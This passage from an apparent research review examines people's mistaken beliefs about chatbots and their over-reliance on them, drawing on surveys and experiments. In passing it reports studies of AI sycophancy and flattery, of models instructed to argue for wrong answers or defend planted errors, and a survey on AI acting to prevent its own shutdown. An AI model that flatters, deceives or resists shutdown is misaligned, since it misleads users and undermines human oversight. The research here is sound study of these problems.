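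When Huang and colleagues let the workers in their model misjudge the AI, those who overestimated it delegated more, and the institution was more often worse off than without AI. Those who underestimated it did more work by hand, which reduced both the gains and the losses. The model assumes rational workers, and Huang and colleagues do not test its predictions. They do show how to fit it to data, using a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI's help. The clinician agreed with the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI, but took about a third less time with it. The AI alone agreed with the experts on every finding in 14 cases. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the AI did harm, but the figures fit a person who trades some accuracy for speed.

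Agents make it easier to misjudge *q* because they carry out many steps in a row. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, a 20-step task succeeds only 82% of the time. A user who applies the 99% figure to the whole task will skip a check that the bookkeeper's numbers would justify. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm an agent's steps, warns that optimistic benchmark figures can lead users to check less or stop checking altogether.

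### Why a better model can do worse in use

The bookkeeper needs only one estimate of accuracy because the task is always of the same kind, but most people use a chatbot for many kinds of task and have to judge which ones it will do well. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) presents a theory based on this judgement. In it, *b*(*x*|*f*) is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly. In the simplest version, the person uses the model for every question where this belief exceeds a threshold *τ*.

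The threshold depends on how bad a mistake is. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −*α*, using the model is worthwhile when *b* − *α*(1 − *b*) > 0, or *b* > *α*/(1 + *α*). The threshold is 50% when a mistake is as bad as a right answer is good, and 99% when a mistake is 99 times as bad.

An ordinary benchmark puts the same questions to every model. In use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on the model. Let *h*(*x*|*f*) be the share of a person's questions to model *f* that are question *x*, and let *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's performance in use is then

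Σₓ *h*(*x*|*f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The table adds invented beliefs and a user with 100 questions on each topic and a threshold of 0.8.

| Topic | Weaker model | Belief in it | Stronger model | Belief in it |
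|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | 0.95 | Right | 0.95 |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | 0.10 | Wrong | 0.90 |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | 0.10 | Right | 0.90 |
| **Right answers in use** | **100 of 100 (100%)** | | **200 of 300 (67%)** | |

The stronger model correctly answers every question that the weaker one does, and 100 more. Yet a larger share of the answers it gives the user are wrong, because the user saw that it could do advanced mathematics and assumed that it could do easier mathematics too.

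Vafa and colleagues prove that a stronger model can score lower than a weaker one when people choose which questions to ask each. They take one question that the stronger model gets wrong and another that the weaker one gets right. If people ask the stronger model only the first question and the weaker model only the second, the stronger scores 0 and the weaker scores 1. This works for almost any two models, because it requires only that the stronger one makes a mistake somewhere and the weaker one gets something right. The proof doesn't show that people often choose questions this badly.

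The share of right answers is also an incomplete measure of how well a model serves its user. In the example, the stronger model gave 200 right answers, twice as many as the weaker. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −*α* and a question the user kept back 0, the stronger model scores 200 − 100*α* and the weaker model scores 100. The stronger model does worse only if *α* is greater than 1, meaning that a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. At the user's threshold of 0.8, *α* is 4, and the stronger model scores −200.

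The share of right answers doesn't measure under-reliance. Suppose the user first sees the stronger model fail at single-variable calculus, concludes that it can't do multivariable calculus either, and uses it only for arithmetic. Its performance in use rises to 100%, but the user misses 100 right answers that the model would have given.

### How people generalise from what they have seen

Over-reliance and under-reliance both come from inferring how a model will do on one question from how it did on another. Vafa and colleagues call this inference the human generalization function. They write it *b*(*x*|*x*′, *f*), a person's belief about whether model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, after seeing its answer to *x*′. To measure it, they asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and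 asked again. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from two benchmarks, covering 79 tasks that range from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they often gave reasons that would make sense if the model were a person. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." The pattern was regular enough that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's minds. Its predictions also suggest that people change their beliefs more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

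Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight models. When mistakes and right answers counted equally, larger models generally did better, and GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1. The order changed as mistakes were given more weight, and at the 99% threshold GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, one of the smallest models, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

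That finding is weaker than the theory behind it. GPT-4 still ranked first at the 90% threshold, and the gap at 99% is small for a test on 500 pairs of questions. The beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people believe, and the score doesn't apply the threshold to those estimates. Because mistakes are weighted so heavily, the score is roughly the average doubt about the answers a model got wrong. The estimated belief in those answers was therefore a little over 60% for both models, so someone who insisted on 99% would seldom have used either.

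A smaller test in the same paper relies on people's stated beliefs. Participants saw answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or a model had given them. Their predictions about further answers were more accurate when the answers came from a person than when they came from a model.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) offer the explanation that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, and they lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

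They also tested how this affects people's choices. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. The humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to give the AI only the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain "black box". Using the AI for everything gives an average success rate of 66%, against 72% for the best plan and about 50% for never using it, so in this set-up over-reliance lowered success less than under-reliance.

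The same habit can lead people to avoid a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents mistakes by a chatbot that gives generally accurate advice on childcare. The wrong answers were all equally useless, but some participants saw misunderstandings that a person might plausibly make, while others saw stranger ones. Of those who saw the plausible mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

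The models in these studies are obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence about current products. People's expectations of AI may change more slowly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicting the choices of a later model, GPT-4o, tended to expect it to choose as they would.

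Newer models still have uneven abilities. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on long editing jobs in many fields and found them ready to take over work in some fields, such as Python programming, but not in less common ones. Performance in a short exchange did not always predict performance in a long one, so a careful user who tries a model on two pages before giving it two hundred may still be misled.

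## What surveys and interviews show about people's beliefs

### How a chatbot produces its answers

Many Americans think a chatbot looks up its answers. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses their published data, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. The remaining 28% chose the best answer, that it guesses which words should come next. The share was about the same among regular users, at 27%.

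The poll probably overstates both how many people believe that chatbots predict words (28%) and how many believe in a hidden writer (6%). Someone guessing at random among the four answers would choose word prediction a quarter of the time. When the pollsters asked what chatbots do, 86% of respondents answered correctly, but 5% said that chatbots mainly play video games and another 5% said that they control robots. A few per cent of people seem to choose odd answers to any question, so hardly anyone may believe in the hidden writer.

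Careless answers can't explain the 45%, but that figure probably includes both people with a rough but usable picture of web search and people who imagine a store of ready-made answers. Many chatbots now do look things up on the web, though they can still misreport what a page says. The question did not name a product, so someone who had watched a chatbot list its sources might reasonably choose "looking up" over "guessing".

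*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) surveyed 500 US users of language models. 68% said they used the models to find facts quickly, as they would use a search engine.

The blog post suggests that the database belief may cause many problems with AI misinformation, because people trust what they think is a verified fact. That is plausible, but the results don't show whether people who chose the database check answers less often than people who chose word prediction. Someone can also picture a database and expect it to contain mistakes.

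Knowing that chatbots invent things should matter more for safety than knowing how they do it. About half the Searchlight respondents (51%) correctly explained what an AI "hallucination" is, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it. The question partly tests vocabulary, though, because someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant may never have heard the word "hallucination". The same problem affects a YouGov (2026) survey in which 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, correctly identified "LLM" (large language model).

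### What people mean by "AI"

Most surveys ask about "AI" in general, and respondents may be thinking of different things. In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 3% named search engines. These answers show what people associate with the word rather than how well they understand the technology, but they mean that about seven in ten people asked about "AI" may not think of a chatbot first.

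People rate AI differently depending on the task. In spring 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 US adults to compare AI with professionals in various jobs. For translation, 47% thought AI was better and 19% thought it was worse. For medical diagnosis, 22% thought it was better and 38% worse, and for therapy the figures were 10% and 55%. YouGov didn't ask about a specific product, so the results can't show whether any one respondent overestimates the chatbot they use.

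The answers may also reflect a general attitude to AI. When YouGov asked what AI would be able to do in ten years, 45% expected it to be better than professional translators, almost the same share as thought it already was. Few respondents can have expected AI not to improve at translation in that time.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reports that just under half of US adults correctly judge AI's ability to deceive people. This result depends on what respondents mean by "deceive", since some people who know that chatbots give false answers may think that deception requires intent. The institute reports that even fewer adults correctly judge AI's ability to act to prevent its own shutdown, which is relevant to the belief that an agent will always do as it is told.

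### Knowledge, confidence and willingness to use AI

As people use AI more, their confidence that they understand it appears to grow faster than their understanding. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% of 5,154 US adults said in summer 2026 that they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Daily users averaged 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics.

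A low score on the 2024 version of the quiz can reflect doubt as well as error, because respondents could answer "not sure", which earned no point. Answer keys also go out of date. In an older quiz that *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* describes, researchers marked 79% of respondents wrong for saying that AI could write basic software programs by itself, an answer that would be right today.

*Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S.*, on a 2024 Rutgers survey, reports that people with more education and higher incomes knew more about AI and were more likely to use and trust it. The survey found that 29% of people with graduate degrees got at least five of eight questions right, compared with 20% of people without a college degree. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing little about AI makes people more willing to use it, which would mean that warnings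 tend to miss the people who most need them. But graduates are also more likely to have office jobs in which AI is useful, so their knowledge may have little to do with their willingness.

Comparisons of users with non-users show almost no difference in knowledge. In the Searchlight data, 49% of users and 52% of non-users knew what a hallucination was, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, because people can learn about AI by using it. Those who knew least might have been the most willing to start using it, and then caught up.

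Knowing about chatbots' faults may also keep people from using them. Among the half of adults in the Pew survey who don't use chatbots, six in ten said that lack of interest was a major reason (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next, and fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason. Some of these people may be under-relying on chatbots because they correctly believe that chatbots make mistakes. To find out whether knowledge changes people's willingness to use AI, researchers would have to measure what people know before they start using it, or change what some of them know.

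### Consciousness and feelings

About 17% of Americans think some current AI systems are sentient, according to Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The figure was 18% in 2021, so the arrival of ChatGPT seems to have made little lasting difference. More people saw AI as having emotions in 2023 than in 2021, but that share had fallen back by 2026.

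The share of people who attribute sentience or consciousness to AI depends heavily on the question asked. In 2023, Sentience Institute found that 20% of people thought some AI systems were sentient, but only 10% thought that ChatGPT was. TweakTown's *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'* describes a University of Waterloo study in which two-thirds of 300 US respondents attributed "some degree of consciousness" to ChatGPT, a wording that can include people who merely hesitate to say it has none. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) combines all three in one question, so the 68% who agreed may include many who were thinking of animals rather than robots.

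In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers to give a probability, rather than a yes or no, that AI systems already had subjective experience. They defined this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were much higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group thought it fairly likely. That minority included people who had published at leading AI conferences, so ignorance of the technology can't fully explain the belief. Philosophers also disagree about consciousness, so no one can confidently call the belief a mistake.

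Beliefs about consciousness could increase or decrease people's reliance on chatbots. Most members of the public in this survey thought an AI would need subjective experience to perform as well as a human therapist, but most of the researchers did not. Someone who shares the public's view and is sure that chatbots feel nothing has a reason to refuse a chatbot's help with their troubles. If someone with the same view finds the help good, they may conclude that the chatbot has feelings.

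A user can also feel understood without believing that a chatbot is conscious. In Rainie's survey, 40% of users said that their main model acts as if it understands them at least some of the time, and 22% said that it seems to express empathy. People who know they are using software could agree with both statements, because "acts as if" and "seems" describe how the output comes across. In a later survey with stronger wording, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 43% of respondents agreed that AI "understands me as a person". But that survey included only people who use AI for emotional or social purposes (1,000 respondents, from a group that makes up about 27% of US adults online), so the two surveys don't show a change over time.

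### Privacy and memory

About seven in ten Americans told Gottfried and colleagues that AI in general would make their personal information less secure, and 3% said more secure. Many people nevertheless trust that their own conversations with AI are private and confidential. Of the people Rainie and Husser surveyed, 31% trusted this "completely" or "quite a lot", while 22% did not trust it at all. The heaviest users were the most trusting.

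| Share of respondents who | Low use | Moderate use | High use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that conversations are private (completely or quite a lot) | 8% | 24% | 47% |
| Trust AI's information and advice (completely or quite a lot) | 11% | 38% | 66% |
| Agree that AI understands them as a person | 14% | 36% | 61% |
| Agree that AI learns from its encounters with them | 57% | 69% | 87% |

People may use AI more because they trust it, or they may come to trust it after months of use without any obvious trouble. Either way, the people most likely to have a long record of private conversations are also the most confident that nobody else will see it.

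The last row can't be marked right or wrong. A user may agree that AI "learns" because the product has a memory store, because the company may train a later model on their chats, or because they wrongly think that the model changes as they type. Interviews are better at separating these beliefs. Zhang and colleagues found four pictures of memory among their 18 Chinese interviewees, most of them students in their early twenties. Some thought that memory lasted for a single chat, some that it added their conversations to the training data, and some that the system processes what they say. One person in this third group described the system extracting the important points and storing them in a separate "memory", which is close to how many products work. Other interviewees said they didn't know, and even an AI researcher among them had never used the feature.

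People's worries depend on what they believe happens to their chats. One interviewee, who thought that chats became training data, feared that the company had been using them that way from the start. Someone who believes that memory ends with the chat doesn't have that reason to limit what they share.

*Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which few participants made much use of chatbots' privacy controls, and many misunderstood what happens when they opt out of training or delete their data. For instance, a company may still store a user's conversations after the user opts out of training.

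*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of six US developers' privacy policies, notes that people rarely read such documents and that reading them all would take hundreds of hours. The policies also disclose practices that users would be unlikely to guess. For example, developers with other large products, such as Google and Meta, disclose that they may use data from those products to train models or personalise chatbots.

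For people who discuss their mental health with chatbots, mistaken beliefs about the law may matter more than mistaken beliefs about the technology. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because it felt private and free of judgement. The study calls this privacy illusory. HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records, does not cover these conversations. Courts can demand them, and companies' terms allow the companies to share the data and train models on it. A user could understand how the model and its memory work and still wrongly assume that the conversations are as confidential as therapy.

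### Beliefs, behaviour and harm

People who doubt that chatbots are private still use them for private matters. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), respondents expressed clear reservations about privacy, yet 47% had used ChatGPT for advice on health and wellness, 35% for personal finances and 27% for mental health support. They may have left out names and other identifying details, so chat logs are better evidence of what people reveal.

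Interviews suggest why the doubts have so little effect. The 21 people interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) had all used chatbots for mental health support. Some worried that companies might store or share what they said without the safeguards that licensed professionals must follow, but they tended to think the benefits outweighed the drawbacks because chatbots were cheaper and easier to reach than a therapist. Explaining the risks better may not change the behavior of people who have already weighed them this way.

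*Engagement-Optimized Care* found that people's ability to protect their privacy depended on the settings and options that companies provided, however much they knew about language models. One participant who knew the companies' policies well did use Claude for almost all conversations about mental health, because its maker, Anthropic, seemed to protect data better.

Surveys contain little evidence about harm, and most of it is self-reported. In Rainie's survey, 23% of users said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on a model's information, and 21% said they had compromised their privacy. These figures don't show whether a mistaken belief was responsible, and they leave out anyone who never discovered their mistake. They could also make the link between mistaken beliefs and harm look weaker than it is, because someone who loses money over a made-up answer may learn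 from it and be among the people who understand chatbots best by the time they are surveyed.

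## Experiments on over-reliance

In an experiment, unlike in a survey, researchers can plant errors in a chatbot's answers and count how many people accept them. It is harder to find out whether those people believed the answers or just didn't think checking was worth the trouble.

### The calibration gap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. Users normally don't see the model's confidence, which for a multiple-choice question is the probability the model gives to the option it picks. For short trivia answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". The 301 participants each read 40 answers with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated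 the chance that each answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues scored both kinds of confidence by their expected calibration error. They sorted the *N* answers into groups *B*ₘ by confidence, and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) · |conf(*B*ₘ) − acc(*B*ₘ)|

Suppose a user is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 50% confident in another 40, of which 18 (45%) are right. The user's error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. If the model's confidence in these answers has an error of 0.04, the calibration gap is 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10.

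People's error was much larger than the model's for all three models. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, their error was about 0.29, and no smaller among people who thought they knew the subject well. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from overconfidence. The choice of questions probably inflated this figure. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover all levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so someone who expected a chatbot's everyday accuracy would look overconfident.

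Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored 0.75 to 0.78 and people scored 0.59 to 0.60, a gap that general optimism can't explain. In the example above, a user who gave every answer a 60% chance of being right would have no calibration error but couldn't tell which answers to check.

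In another set of experiments, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They were less confident when the answer began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This result estimates how people would do with a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence, but the experiments didn't test such a chatbot.

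Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model, but it didn't improve their own answers, because people who could see that an answer was doubtful still didn't know the right one. The doubt would have been useful to someone who could look the answer up. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an option themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

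Honest wording also requires the model to estimate its own accuracy well. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 to state the probability that each of their answers was right. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed the age at which someone would die, given their sex and an age they had already reached, and stated the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, they put the chance at 34% on average, but it was about 10%. A user who trusts these figures will over-rely most on the hardest questions. Reasoning models did much better on the age-at-death test than ordinary chat models, with an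 average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150, so the problem may be smaller in current products.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements rose and fell with the confidence an AI system expressed. Those who had used a highly confident system remained more confident after they were no longer using it.

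### Explanations, sources and a friendly style

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these reasons help users notice mistakes. In their experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two options, helped by "Theta", a fictional assistant whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was right half the time. Participants didn't know this and weren't told afterwards whether an answer was correct. The table shows how often their final answer matched Theta's.

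| What Theta gave | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Chatbots tend to explain their answers anyway, so in practice links would usually accompany an explanation. Adding links to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 83% to 77% and left agreement with right answers almost unchanged.

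Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before Theta gave it. This would explain why people agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, and it means the 78% overstates Theta's influence. The differences between the rows are more reliable, because every participant saw all eight kinds of reply and the researchers paired the kinds of reply with questions at random.

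Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a link got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. The difference may just be that careful people are more likely to click. Even people who clicked got most of these questions wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 70% of the contradictory replies and 83% of the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, anyone reading closely could have seen the contradictions,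 and most people accepted the answers anyway.

The tone of a reply also affects how credible people find it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational, even when it included a claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy. Some participants could press a button to check the information. Nearly half of them did, and trust fell only among those who pressed it.

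Liao and Sundar think a conversational style weakens people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition. If they are right, these users misunderstood what kind of thing they were talking to, and telling them the chatbot's error rate might not have helped. The experiment measured what people found credible but did not ask them to choose a treatment.

### How over-reliant people work

In a longer task, over-reliance may be visible before the person hands in the result. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot with planted errors. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's summary of the article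 contained 11 small factual changes, and its travel advice contained 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices. The chatbot defended these errors when participants challenged them. For the summary and the trip plan, Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance by how many errors remained in the finished work.

People who kept few errors tended to read the task first, paste less and edit what they pasted. One participant wrote that they already had an idea of what they wanted to say and changed the chatbot's replies to fit it. In the travel task, people who kept many errors pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while the more careful ones pasted one to three times. In the ranking task, over-reliant people went back to the chatbot for each item. Some hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted its answer.

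These patterns are correlations in small groups, found by a computer search for recurring sequences of actions. They are also compatible with different beliefs. A person who pastes a whole paragraph may trust it or may be running out of time, since Liu and colleagues had set a 15-minute limit that made the tasks hard to finish without help. The hesitant users' behavior is more informative. They acted on their doubts, but they consulted only the chatbot that had made the mistake.

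### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

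In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. People who could consult it did so on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

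| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 32% |

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people working alone also failed more than half the puzzles. Wrong advice lowered the share of puzzles people solved by 14 percentage points, and right advice raised it by 25. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people who had it still solved about 51% overall, slightly more than those who worked alone. Their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, a larger increase than in their accuracy.

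"Cognitive surrender" describes a state of mind, but Shaw and Nave measured it by people's answers. Someone who thought hard about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would count as having surrendered.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by using questions that few people could answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong, because such details seldom appear in the text models train on.

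In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. When advice appeared on the screen unrequested, they were 35% and 1%. Across the experiments without rewards, people with the AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it. The people with the AI must therefore have given up some answers they knew or could have guessed. One experiment also measured confidence, which was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

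Newer models often answered most of these questions correctly, so people using a current chatbot would have made fewer mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a model that fails, to separate the effect of having an answer from the benefit of having a good one. They have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

### Mistaken belief or saved effort

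Rewards for accuracy can help separate the two explanations, because a reward gives people no reason to check an answer unless they suspect it may be wrong.

Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 people in their third experiment 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Payment gives people a reason to think harder, while feedback shows them that the chatbot makes mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the difference. Even with payment and feedback, people solved only 46% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% of those they did without it.

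In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second time limit made no clear difference to how often people followed the chatbot's wrong advice (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). If people followed the chatbot to save effort, the limit should have made them follow it more often, because time pressure makes thinking harder. In all three experiments, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow the chatbot. This fits the idea that belief matters but doesn't prove it, since people who trust AI may differ in other ways.

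Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback without payment. In their first experiment, 123 students discussed five two-option questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly, 80% of those it had advised correctly half the time, and 61% of those it had always misled.

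Feedback therefore helped, but the 61% is surprising. With two options, advice that is always wrong is as useful as advice that is always right, because students can choose the other option. Those who expected the model to be wrong again should have kept their own answer. They were very unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The rest of the switching seems to come from the model's arguments. Students in this group later rated the model as often wrong, so they could recognise that its advice was unreliable and still find it convincing.

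A second experiment repeated the design with 128 students who received no feedback, and the model's record made no difference to how often it persuaded them. Students did not notice from the conversations alone that the model was always wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that everyday use is often closer to this second experiment, because people ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and the results of advice on diet or careers come late and have many causes. In their fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

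The instructions in the first two experiments warned students that the adviser might be wrong but didn't say it was an AI. The students may therefore have trusted it as much because it argued fluently as because of any belief about language models. They were also poor at judging why it was wrong. Students whom the adviser had always misled thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them, when in fact it had been instructed to do so.

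The film questions provide the best evidence that people don't rely on AI only to save effort. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither paid nor charged for "I don't know". Declining took no effort and was the better choice for anyone who thought an answer less than 50% likely to be right. In the first of these experiments, people who could consult the AI declined only 2% of the questions. Their average confidence was 74 out of 100, but they got 17% of the questions right, which works out to a loss of about 6 cents per question. People without the AI lost about 1 cent per question.

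People who knew that the answers were probably wrong would have had no reason to give them, so most of these participants must have thought that the AI was probably right. That is a reasonable guess when a chatbot is asked about a popular film, but it was false for these questions. With penalties, participants asked for advice slightly less often and got more answers right, so some of them had doubts that they didn't bother to act on when mistakes carried no penalty. Marcoccia and colleagues note that they can't tell from this design whether participants trusted the AI or whether its fluent answers kept them from doubting.

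### Flattery

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with changing someone's mind. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may have worked best on people who were easy to persuade anyway.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments on sycophancy with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked with a model about a real conflict from their own lives. Those whose model took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

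Feedback is unlikely to correct this kind of over-reliance. A person who is told they were right to quarrel with a friend can't look up the correct answer, as a student can after following bad advice about a physics question. If they assume that the chatbot is an impartial judge, they will take its agreement as confirmation that they were right. A user who knows that chatbots tend to flatter has reason to discount the praise, though these experiments don't show whether that knowledge is enough to prevent over-reliance.

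### Insecure code

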